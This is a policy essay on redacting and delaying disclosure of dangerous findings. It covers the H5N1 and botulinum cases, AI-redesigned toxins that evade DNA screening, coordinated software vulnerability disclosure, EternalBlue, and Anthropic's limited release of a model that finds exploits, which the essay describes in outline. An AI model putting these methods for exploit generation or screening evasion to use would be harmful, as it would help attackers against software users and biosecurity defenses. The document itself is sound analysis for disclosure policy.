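NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes the board's procedure for assessing findings, and concedes that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments". Members first ask what harm someone could do with the information, and how soon. They then consider whether it is one of the rare findings that nobody should communicate, whatever the benefits. Such a finding would let people with little skill and ordinary materials cause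 severe harm to large populations in the near future, with no adequate countermeasure. For less extreme findings, members list the benefits to health, farming and science, weigh them against the risks, and recommend what to publish, when, and to whom.

In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions of both papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that the vote was unanimous. The editors were willing to consider this only if flu researchers and health officials around the world could get the missing details.

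The government tried to find a way to share the redacted details with only qualified laboratories. Some organization would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, check the applicants and take the blame for a leak. Export rules also got in the way. They broadly exempt research that scientists publish openly, but an American who sends unpublished details to a foreign laboratory may need a license. After several months, according to Casadevall and colleagues, the board heard that redaction was not feasible, partly because of export rules, and that the journals would have to publish all of the methods and results or none.

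A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. In late March, the board met again to consider revised versions of the papers. It heard new evidence about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing, and one of the authors explained that the altered virus was less deadly to ferrets than members had understood. The board then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific revisions.

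NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm soon, and that health officials could use the results to watch for dangerous strains. It also worried that other countries would see the United States as holding back information they needed. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would immediately help someone who wanted to misuse it, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of the data in the near term.

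One member, Ken Berns, gave another reason for the reversal. In *One Study, Two Paths*, he says the board discovered that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. Both explanations are probably right. The new evidence may be enough to explain the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper. The lack of a way to share the details could have mattered more for Fouchier's, since members who still had doubts about it could no longer choose the compromise they had all supported in December.

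Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, blamed the way officials had run the meeting. In a letter that leaked in April 2012, he charged that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had planned the meeting, had designed the agenda to produce the result, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. According to MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues*, he complained that the experts who addressed the board had "a real conflict of interest" because their laboratories did the same kind of work. He also called the classified briefing nearly useless, as reported in CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). (CIDRAP is the research center that Osterholm directs, and it publishes its own news service.)

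Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, denied all this. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that the board was made up of experts chosen for their impartial advice, and that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. She also said many members had told her the briefing was thorough. Outsiders can't judge who was right about the briefing because it was classified.

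### The Dutch export license

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials wanted to block his paper but had no law designed for this, so the government used export controls meant to stop the spread of weapons. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that European Union rules required a license for applied research in the life sciences but not for fundamental research. Fouchier called his work fundamental, although he had elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a license. He applied under protest and received the license in April 2012, and both papers appeared in full that year.

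His employer challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013, a district court ruled for the government. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015, but only because the medical center had received its license and so had nothing to appeal. The judges did not decide whether the government could require one. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that the common view was that scientists still needed a license, and that anyone who wanted to contest this should go to court before applying. As in the *Progressive* case, a government had restrained publication and no higher court had ruled on whether it could.

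In 2011, the main fear about this kind of research was that terrorists would copy the experiments. After a series of safety lapses at US government laboratories in 2014, people outside the security world worried more that a virus would escape by accident, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018). The US government paused some of the experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017. The way a risk is framed can matter a great deal. Redaction is a natural response to the fear of terrorists because it limits who can read about an experiment, but it does little to prevent accidents in the laboratory doing the work.

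### The toxin that other scientists could not check

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick baby. It was apparently the first new type in more than 40 years, and they reported that no available antitoxin worked against it. They published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but, with the journal's agreement, left out the toxin's genetic sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before an antitoxin existed.

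Here the request for secrecy came from the scientist. The California department at first indicated to the media that federal agencies were behind the decision, but retracted this in a statement to NPR (*Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin*, 2014). George Korch, a senior adviser at the federal health department, also wrote in the journal that the government had not recommended withholding the sequence and had placed no conditions on publication (*Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, 2014). This case shows that readers may be wrong to assume a security agency asked for secrecy when an institution withholds something on security grounds.

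Several experts thought the decision was wise. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom the editors had consulted, called it "responsible and prudent" in NPR's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014), since there would be no defense if someone misused the toxin. One of the journal's outside reviewers agreed that immediate release was too risky but advised against publishing without the sequence, writing that such a paper would have little value for medicine or biodefense. The reviewer suggested that the authors wait a year or two and publish everything once countermeasures existed.

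The editors had expected Arnon's team to share its data and the bacterial strain with reputable scientists, but other laboratories had great difficulty getting either. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 to test whether existing treatments worked, but did not receive it until January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, told NPR that when he asked for the sequence, Arnon suggested that he search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel suspected that the toxin was only a hybrid of known types. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that nobody could properly assess the discovery without access to the materials. The California department chose not to reply to his letter.

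Rummel was largely right. In June 2015, scientists from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that an existing antitoxin neutralized the toxin, which had a hybrid structure and was probably not a new type. The CDC's Susan Maslanka guessed in an interview with CIDRAP that the California team had got a different result because it used an older antitoxin that may have lost strength. The original finding may have been an honest mistake, but the secrecy helped delay its correction. For the roughly 20 months between the announcement and the correction, the alarming claim was public while the evidence against it was hard to get.

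The CDC's early results also made the sequence safer to release. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published it in December 2014, after learning that an antitoxin appeared to work. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, complained in a commentary that other researchers had to determine the sequence again from the strain. He praised the original decision to warn the public without publishing the sequence, but thought Arnon's team should have shared it confidentially with qualified laboratories. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or that a sunset clause could set a date for its release.

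### Screening software and managed access

A more recent case involved such a third party. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker to test the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to spot dangerous orders. They used AI to rewrite the genetic code for a known toxin and sent the results to four companies. Nearly all of the rewritten sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025). At a workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, told the researchers they probably shouldn't distribute their paper.

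The researchers did not publish their full account until October 2, 2025, in *Science*. By then, a team from several organizations had developed and deployed better screening algorithms, according to Microsoft's page for *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The paper disclosed the gap and how the companies had narrowed it. The researchers withheld the most sensitive data and code from the paper and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

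This arrangement is called managed access, which means giving sensitive data or methods only to vetted applicants while publishing the rest. Researchers apply to IBBIS and explain who they are and why they want the material. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and successful applicants sign a confidentiality agreement. IBBIS can also release material that is no longer dangerous. The arrangement is close to what Keim had wanted. IBBIS has some stake in it, however, because one of the paper's authors, Tessa Alexanian, worked there.

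The paper showed that software had missed the rewritten sequences, but not that anyone could use them to make a working toxin. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, followed up on that question in the laboratory, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous proteins. This check was not fully independent, because Wittmann and Horvitz worked on both papers, but government scientists at NIST took part. Nobody could do such a check on the botulinum toxin until the strain reached other laboratories.

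Managed access can also cover the AI tools themselves. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose it for models that help design or analyze biological molecules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published their proposal. Users would have to show more to get access to riskier tools. Carter and Butchello also want access to be fair, which is difficult because a rule that favors well-known institutions would keep out many legitimate scientists in poorer countries.

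### What redaction needs in order to work

These four cases suggest that deciding to cut something from a paper is easier than deciding who may see the cut material, which someone has to keep doing for years. The NSABB recommended redaction in 2011 before anyone had agreed to manage access, and within four months it was choosing between full publication and none. In the botulinum case, Arnon's team managed access itself and shared very little. Only IBBIS, among these custodians, had a procedure ready when the paper appeared.

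US policy makes little provision for redaction. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the NSABB for nine years, understand Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research to mean that the government must either classify a finding or leave it open. The botulinum researchers were able to redact their findings because they did so voluntarily, and even then Casadevall and colleagues knew of no formal review of whether this complied with export rules. Most life-science journals also lack written policies for assessing such risks, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*.

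The main argument for redaction is that a journal can publish a withheld detail later but cannot take back one it has published. However, delay can also cause irreversible harm. Rummel pointed out that without at least part of the botulinum sequence, laboratory tests could not identify patients poisoned by the toxin. If there had been an outbreak in those months, doctors might have missed it.

Defenders of redaction also argue that few people have a legitimate use for the dangerous details. Most readers of the bird flu papers needed to know only that the virus could become transmissible between mammals. But nobody can list the legitimate users in advance, especially during an epidemic. When Chinese researchers quickly shared the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, they helped scientists everywhere, including many who had never worked on such viruses. *Would data access controls have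 slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026) discusses this problem for a proposed system of access levels for biological data.

Redacting a finding can be useful even if it stays secret for only two years, provided people spend that time on a defense. The synthesis companies did so, but the botulinum researchers mostly could not. Critics of redaction say that secrets leak, and there are good reasons not to rely on permanent secrecy. Fouchier had already announced his first results at a conference in Malta before any official tried to restrict them. Arnon's team kept the toxin's sequence off computer hard drives because he worried that hackers or a request under California's public records law would expose it. An author who dislikes an editor's decision can also now post a paper online without a journal.

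A more serious objection is that redaction slows work on countermeasures. The botulinum case supports this, though the delay came mostly from the refusal to share the strain and sequence with qualified laboratories. Arnon's team could have kept the sequence out of the journal and still sent it to the CDC in 2011.

Conflicts of interest can favor either publication or secrecy. Osterholm feared that flu researchers would favor publication because the decision would affect their own work. Patterson replied that the board's members were experts chosen for their impartial advice. That addresses part of the concern, but impartial members can still be misled if the experts who brief them have a stake in the result. A scientist who withholds data for security reasons also keeps it from competitors, and Keim wrote that it is unethical to impede rivals for personal or commercial motives when public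 health is at stake. Even without proof that anyone has done this, the person with the most to gain from exclusive data should not decide who gets access to it.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

An AI lab that finds a dangerous capability faces much the same problem as these biologists, and it can't take the finding back after publishing it either. Anthropic tested whether its model could design DNA that evades screening, and that test concerns the same software as Wittmann's paper. A lab could publish its score on such a test and let an outside custodian show the designs to synthesis companies.

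The comparison is weaker on who decides what to disclose. In each biology case, journal editors had a say in publication. They delayed the milk paper, set a condition for redacting the bird flu papers, and sent the botulinum papers to a reviewer who objected. An AI lab writes and publishes its own system card, so no editor can refuse to print a claim because its evidence is missing. The lab may also choose which outsiders see the full version and, as Anthropic did with METR, keep the right to redact what those outsiders publish.

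Scientists and AI labs also have different incentives to publish. Scientists build their careers on publications, so they usually want to publish as much as they can, and officials have to persuade them to hold back. A lab earns money from its model, which it can sell without publishing every test. A detailed account of a dangerous capability might scare off customers, help competitors or invite regulation, though it might also advertise how powerful the model is. Labs left to themselves would therefore probably withhold more than the biology cases suggest, so the clauses in AI laws that permit some redactions matter more.

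An AI lab's findings are also harder to correct because the lab owns the model and can refuse to hand it over. Arnon's team controlled its strain for years, but once federal scientists had the strain, they could test the toxin and determine its sequence without the team's help. Outsiders can test an AI model that is on sale, but usually only with its safeguards on, and the lab may have based its most worrying result on a version without them. They can't test an unreleased model at all unless the lab agrees.

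In one respect, though, an AI lab's secrets should be easier to release. A toxin may remain dangerous for decades, but a lab can retire a model and delete the version without safeguards. After that, a transcript showing how someone got around the model's refusals might be fairly harmless, and the lab could publish it on a date set in advance. A working weapon design in the transcript would be as dangerous as ever, so someone would still have to remove it before publication.

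## Delayed disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Keim wanted the release date for the botulinum sequence to be fixed in advance. Such dates are routine in software security. A researcher who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break into a program or crash it, usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure. In principle, the details stay secret only until users can protect themselves.

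### How a deadline works

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a web browser that lets a doctored image take over the computer displaying it. She confirms that the flaw is real, often by writing an exploit, which is code or data that takes advantage of it. She then reports it privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer group that makes the browser, and sets a deadline for publication. The vendor writes a patch, a code change that removes the flaw, and sends it to users. She publishes the technical details after users have had some time to install the patch, or when the deadline arrives.

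A disclosure deadline matters because the vendor and its customers have different interests. The vendor pays for the patch, while the customers suffer most of the harm from an attack and can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. A researcher who promised to wait as long as necessary would give the vendor little reason to hurry. With a deadline, the customers will find out about the flaw on a known day, whether or not a patch exists.

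Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-known disclosure deadlines. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes then, but it may grant a grace period to a vendor that can deliver one within 14 more days. In that case, it publishes on day 120. When attackers are already using the flaw against people, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

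Google's Project Zero published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed its deadline, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). It added a grace period after the resulting controversy. By the time Google revised the policy for 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7 percent of the reported flaws within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. That rate is consistent with deadlines working, but nobody sent vendors similar reports without a deadline for comparison.

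In July 2025, Google Project Zero began a trial in which it names the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end, all within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). For example, its *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks that the team reported on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Readers don't learn what the flaw is, but they know it exists and roughly when the secrecy will end. Under its redaction policy, Anthropic promises to tell readers about each cut and try to give a reason, but it doesn't promise an end date, so a passage can stay secret indefinitely.

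### What researchers knew before AI, and what has changed

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that at any given moment a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Vendors also moved faster on severe flaws. The study measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mostly as a threat of publication. That threat can only work if vendors want to avoid publication.

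In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied more than 200 exploits for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the vendor. The finders had kept these flaws secret, and the flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stock of them. At a steady rate, a secret flaw would have about a 75 percent chance (0.943⁵) of lasting five years without an outsider disclosing it.

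This figure could reassure governments that collect flaws, since keeping a flaw secret does the public little harm if nobody else will find it. But the figure may be too low. The data came mainly from one group of skilled researchers, whose discoveries may have been unusually hard to repeat. The count would also have missed cases where a foreign spy agency found the same flaw, because the agency would have kept it secret.

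Both studies describe a time when people searched for the flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the RAND researchers found it took about three weeks to turn a flaw into an exploit. With AI, hackers can now do it within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The same article cites a March finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses disclosure and exploitation statistics to conclude that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and attack. Kovacs's *Google* (2026), a report on that analysis, adds that the flaws AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

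If many people can run the same search, outsiders probably find more than 5.7 percent of secretly held flaws each year. For illustration, if they found half of them each year, a flaw's chance of staying secret for five years would fall from 75 percent to about 3 percent. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) argues that governments that hack could lose exploits this way.

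AI agents can now find a software flaw from just a hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, who had heard of a security problem in some open-source software. His AI agents found the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", and he could have exploited it well before the public patch. If his experience is typical, Project Zero's list of vendors and products helps attackers more than it did when the trial began, although they still have a lot of code to search in a system as large as macOS.

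Shortening the deadlines would help only if vendors can write patches faster, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. An essay in Lawfare compares the problem to hospitals in the Covid-19 pandemic, which struggled because patients arrived faster than staff could treat them. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI has proposed for flaws found by AI. The process is drawn from the PHP programming language, and the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That choice is becoming more important because anyone who learns of a flaw early can now act on it almost at once.

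### When the government keeps a flaw

A government that finds a flaw may prefer not to report it at all, because it can use the flaw to spy on other countries or disrupt their systems. American agencies decide such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where an "equity" is an agency's or the public's stake in the decision. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the Trump administration published the process's charter in November 2017, amid concern over stolen government hacking tools.

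Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it for review. Representatives of several agencies then weigh four sets of interests, which CIO Dive lists as defense, commerce, relations with international partners, and a combined group of intelligence, law enforcement and operations. The reviewers either have the vendor told or "restrict" the flaw, which means withholding it. They reconsider restricted flaws each year. The NSA, which has a large interest in using flaws, serves as the secretariat.

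Coordinated disclosure covers more than this process does. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors coordinate, points out that its charter covers only whether to tell the vendor about a flaw. The charter makes no commitment about when a patch should be ready or when the public should be told. CERT/CC also notes that if an agency uses a flaw it has kept secret, someone may observe the attack.

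A large exception also lets agencies leave a flaw out of the process if it is "subject to restrictions by partner agreements and sensitive operations". Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized this wording in a blog post quoted by Threatpost. Nondisclosure agreements can also restrict disclosure of flaws that do go through the process. Critics in Dark Reading (2017) say such agreements are common because governments often buy hacking tools and the seller can insist on secrecy. In 2016, before the charter was public, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method without the technical details.

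An agency might argue that the exception covers newly found flaws that an AI lab shared with it under a contract with a confidentiality clause, which would keep those flaws out of the review. The lab could have added the clause for an ordinary commercial reason, such as hiding its methods from competitors. The charter would not stop the lab from telling the vendor about the flaws itself, but the contract might prevent it from doing so.

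Jason Healey and Michael Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026) argues that the process must change to handle the coming surge of flaws found by AI. It also notes that the NSA's own hackers have sometimes wanted to report a flaw because it was so dangerous. The agency's interests are therefore more mixed than its critics tend to assume, but the most famous flaw it kept secret shows how long it can delay a report.

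### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files between computers. It let an attacker take over a machine across a network without the user doing anything. According to a May 2017 *Washington Post* investigation by Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg, the agency used it for more than five years, and some officials worried about what would happen if it got out. Former officials told the reporters that it produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence.

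In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking NSA tools it had obtained. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published the EternalBlue exploit a month later. In May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. The United States later blamed North Korea. In June, another program, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion.

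Secrecy was only one of the causes, since a patch had existed for two months when WannaCry struck and many victims had not installed it. But a report five years earlier would have given them far longer to install it, and many of the vulnerable computers would have been replaced in the meantime. McDonald, writing in Cyber Defense Magazine, used WannaCry as his example of how keeping an exploit secret can put everyone at risk. The agency's decision also assumed that it could keep its own collection secure. It could judge how likely someone was to rediscover the flaw, but the leak came from that collection.

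### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced a similar choice on a larger scale in April 2026, when it had a model that could find thousands of software flaws. On April 7 it announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and instead of releasing it publicly, offered it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners, mostly large technology and security companies such as Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Some open-source developers also received access. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair the most important software before similar models became widely available.

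Anthropic was open about what Claude Mythos Preview could do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic's researchers also tested whether it could turn a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched into working exploits. It did so 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while the two earlier models in the comparison took complete control of none.

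The researchers also explained their method, which is simple. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw repeatedly, they assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen problems. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the internet.

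In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained that the model's skill at exploitation was a main reason for limiting its release. Their greatest concern was that the model could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack.

Anthropic disclosed very little about individual flaws. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, so it described the rest only in general terms or left them out. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and it was justified. Vendors may not yet have heard of many of the flaws, so the low percentage doesn't show that they were slow to patch. Anthropic had been testing the model for about a month, and it had human specialists check the most serious findings before reporting them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with false alarms.

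Readers therefore had good evidence that the model could find serious flaws, but they could not verify the total. Anthropic wrote that it had found thousands of high-severity and critical flaws. Its contractors had by then reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. From this, the company projected more than a thousand further critical flaws, assuming the unreviewed reports were as good as the reviewed ones, which they may not have been. Such unverifiable totals are one reason people later argued over whether Anthropic had oversold the model.

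### Proving something later without revealing it now

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims "difficult to verify". To make up for this, they published cryptographic commitments, which let someone prove that they had a particular document at an earlier date.

Suppose a lab learns in June that an email program, Acme Mail, accepts an empty password. To make a commitment, the lab writes a note, "Acme Mail 4.2 accepts an empty password," and adds a long random number. It runs both through a hash, a scrambling function like the one behind the NIST curve seeds, and gets a string of characters that begins, say, 9c41. The lab publishes only the string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the note, and the random number keeps people from testing guesses at the sentence.

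In December, after Acme has fixed the problem, the lab publishes the note and the random number. Anyone can run them through the same function and see whether the string matches. Changing even "4.2" to "4.3" in the note would produce a completely different string. With a good hash function, such as the SHA-3 that Anthropic used, there is no practical way to find a second note that gives the same string. If the string matches, the lab must therefore have written the note by June.

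Anthropic published such strings for several of its unpatched flaws and exploits. One covers a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, software that keeps different customers' programs separate on a shared computer. Anthropic promised to replace each string with a link to the document behind it no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For anything it had reported by the day of the announcement, that deadline fell on August 20, 2026. Flaws still waiting for a human check in April had no deadline yet because Anthropic hadn't reported them, and an outsider can't tell from a string when Anthropic sent the report.

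A commitment shows only that a document existed and has not changed since. Others must still test whether the flaw was real and as serious as described, which they can do on an old copy of the software. The strings cover only the examples that Anthropic chose, so opening all of them would not confirm that there were thousands more flaws.

Labs could use the same method for redacted risk reports. A lab could publish a hash of each passage it cut and reveal the passage once it was safe. Readers would then know that nobody had softened the text in the meantime. An outside reviewer who had seen the full report could also confirm that the hashes matched the cut passages without revealing them.

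### The federal clearinghouse

The US government has since set up its own system for handling these discoveries. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the clearinghouse should coordinate searches for flaws to avoid duplicated work, confirm which flaws are real, and help get patches to the right places. The Treasury consults the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks.

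The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. In the announcement, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth spoke of "bringing a wartime footing to the cyber domain" (White House (2026)). The security language here supports repair, since the clearinghouse's stated purpose is to patch flaws faster. Reports come in through VINCE, a website run by Carnegie Mellon. According to the law firm Steptoe, the site eventually posts the flaws and suggested remedies publicly. The Next Web's *The White House's Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* relays an assessment that nothing in the announcement suggests the government can force a company to fix anything.

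Gold Eagle could delay publication, but more through slow review than by order. The executive order sets no date by which the clearinghouse must publish a flaw, and section 2(d) gives no official the power to forbid publication. A finder can also bypass the system. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programs. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a program of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. Steptoe already advises companies to prepare public statements that allow for disclosure on a schedule the government coordinates. A lab that waited its turn would lose the benefit of a deadline unless it also told the vendor directly and set its own.

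Some officials will see flaws before the public does because someone has to sort the reports, and it matters which officials they are. CISA's job is defense, but the NSA also breaks into foreign systems. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes Gold Eagle as housed in the Treasury with support from the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs. The order neither gives the NSA's hackers access to unpatched flaws nor bars them from it. It also doesn't mention the equities process, so it leaves open whether an agency could ask to keep a flaw that a lab had submitted for repair. A rule that no agency may use a flaw it learned of through Gold Eagle would remove much of the worry and probably make companies more willing to report.

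The clearinghouse also collects many unpatched flaws in one place, which Moussouris called "a juicy target for adversaries". The history of EternalBlue makes her concern credible. She thinks Gold Eagle may still be useful if it confirms findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone who needs them.

Section 3 of the order could give the government a more important head start. It provides for developers to offer agencies their most capable hacking models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, though developers can decline. An agency with such a model could search for flaws itself instead of waiting for someone to report them. CPO Magazine mentions reports that the NSA and CISA have already used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. That work is defensive, but the same search applied to commercial software would find flaws in widely used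 products. The government would then decide through the equities process whether to tell the vendor, and the lab that built the model might never learn of the flaws.

### Abilities that nobody can patch

Once enough people have installed a patch, publishing a flaw's details helps other programmers more than it helps attackers. Anthropic could therefore explain the OpenBSD flaw almost line by line. There is no equivalent point for details of a model's general ability to find flaws. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for hacking. Those improvements also make the model better at repairing software, so an update that removed the skill would probably make it a worse programmer.

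A lab can control who uses its model. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic announced publicly what its model could do but gave access to only a few users. Publishing the search method did little harm under this arrangement because the method is not much use without a capable model. That protection weakens as other models improve, and a lab can't take back a method it has published.

If a lab concealed an ability altogether, it would face none of the pressures that make coordinated disclosure work. The lab would be both the finder and the vendor, so no outside researcher would be holding it to a 90-day deadline. There would also be no patch to wait for, and the lab could truthfully give the same reason for secrecy year after year.

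Some events could still serve as an end point for secrecy. When rivals sell models with the same ability, keeping it secret protects hardly anyone. Access can also widen as defenders catch up. Anthropic itself chose when to widen access to its models. In August 2026, four months after Project Glasswing began, it put the successor model, Mythos 5, into its security product and started a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

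When a lab first withholds a finding, it could instead promise that by a set date it will either publish the finding or explain publicly why it needs longer, much as a vendor must ask Project Zero for a grace period. Any date would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is Project Zero's 90-day deadline, which vendors have mostly learned to meet.

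## What defense contracts require and restrict

A lab that has sold its model to the military may not be free to choose when it publishes. Its contract can require permission before it releases certain information, and some of its employees may have promised the government to keep secrets. The military can also influence a lab that has no such obligations, because the lab might lose a large customer by embarrassing it.

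### Rules on what a contractor may say

People who receive a security clearance sign an agreement not to reveal classified information without authorization. The duty continues after they leave the job, and they can lose the clearance or be prosecuted for breaking it. Some must also submit their writing to the government for approval before publishing it, a process called prepublication review. A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, to do classified work. It must then get government approval before publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract.

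These duties apply to particular information, so a cleared engineer can usually still publish a test she ran on her lab's own model with public data. Deciding what she can publish is harder if she has attended a classified briefing on foreign hackers and then writes the hacking chapter of a system card. She might leave out a point she could have learned from a newspaper because she no longer remembers where she heard it.

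Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. It includes information that a company creates or holds for the government. It doesn't include a company's own information, kept on its own systems, that it neither got from the government nor made for it. Information from a lab's routine tests before a commercial release would normally not be CUI, but information from a test that the Pentagon ordered could be.

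A standard clause in defense contracts, *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016), bars a contractor from giving outsiders unclassified information about any part of the contract "or any program related to this contract". The clause is part of DFARS, the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. It allows disclosure if the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, approves it in writing, if the information is already public, or if it comes from work that the parties have agreed is fundamental research. The Department of Defense (2013) revised the fundamental research exception in a separate rule. Under DFARS *204.404-70 Additional contract clauses*, officials should use the clause when a contractor will handle or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive to release.

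Suppose a lab adapts a model for the Pentagon and discovers during the work that the model can disable a common type of radio network. The clause would stop the lab from publishing this finding without approval. The clause would be much harder to apply to a hacking test that the lab ran on its commercial model for its own system card. But "any program related to this contract" is broad, and a cautious lawyer might advise the lab to ask for approval first.

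### Agreements outside the usual purchasing rules

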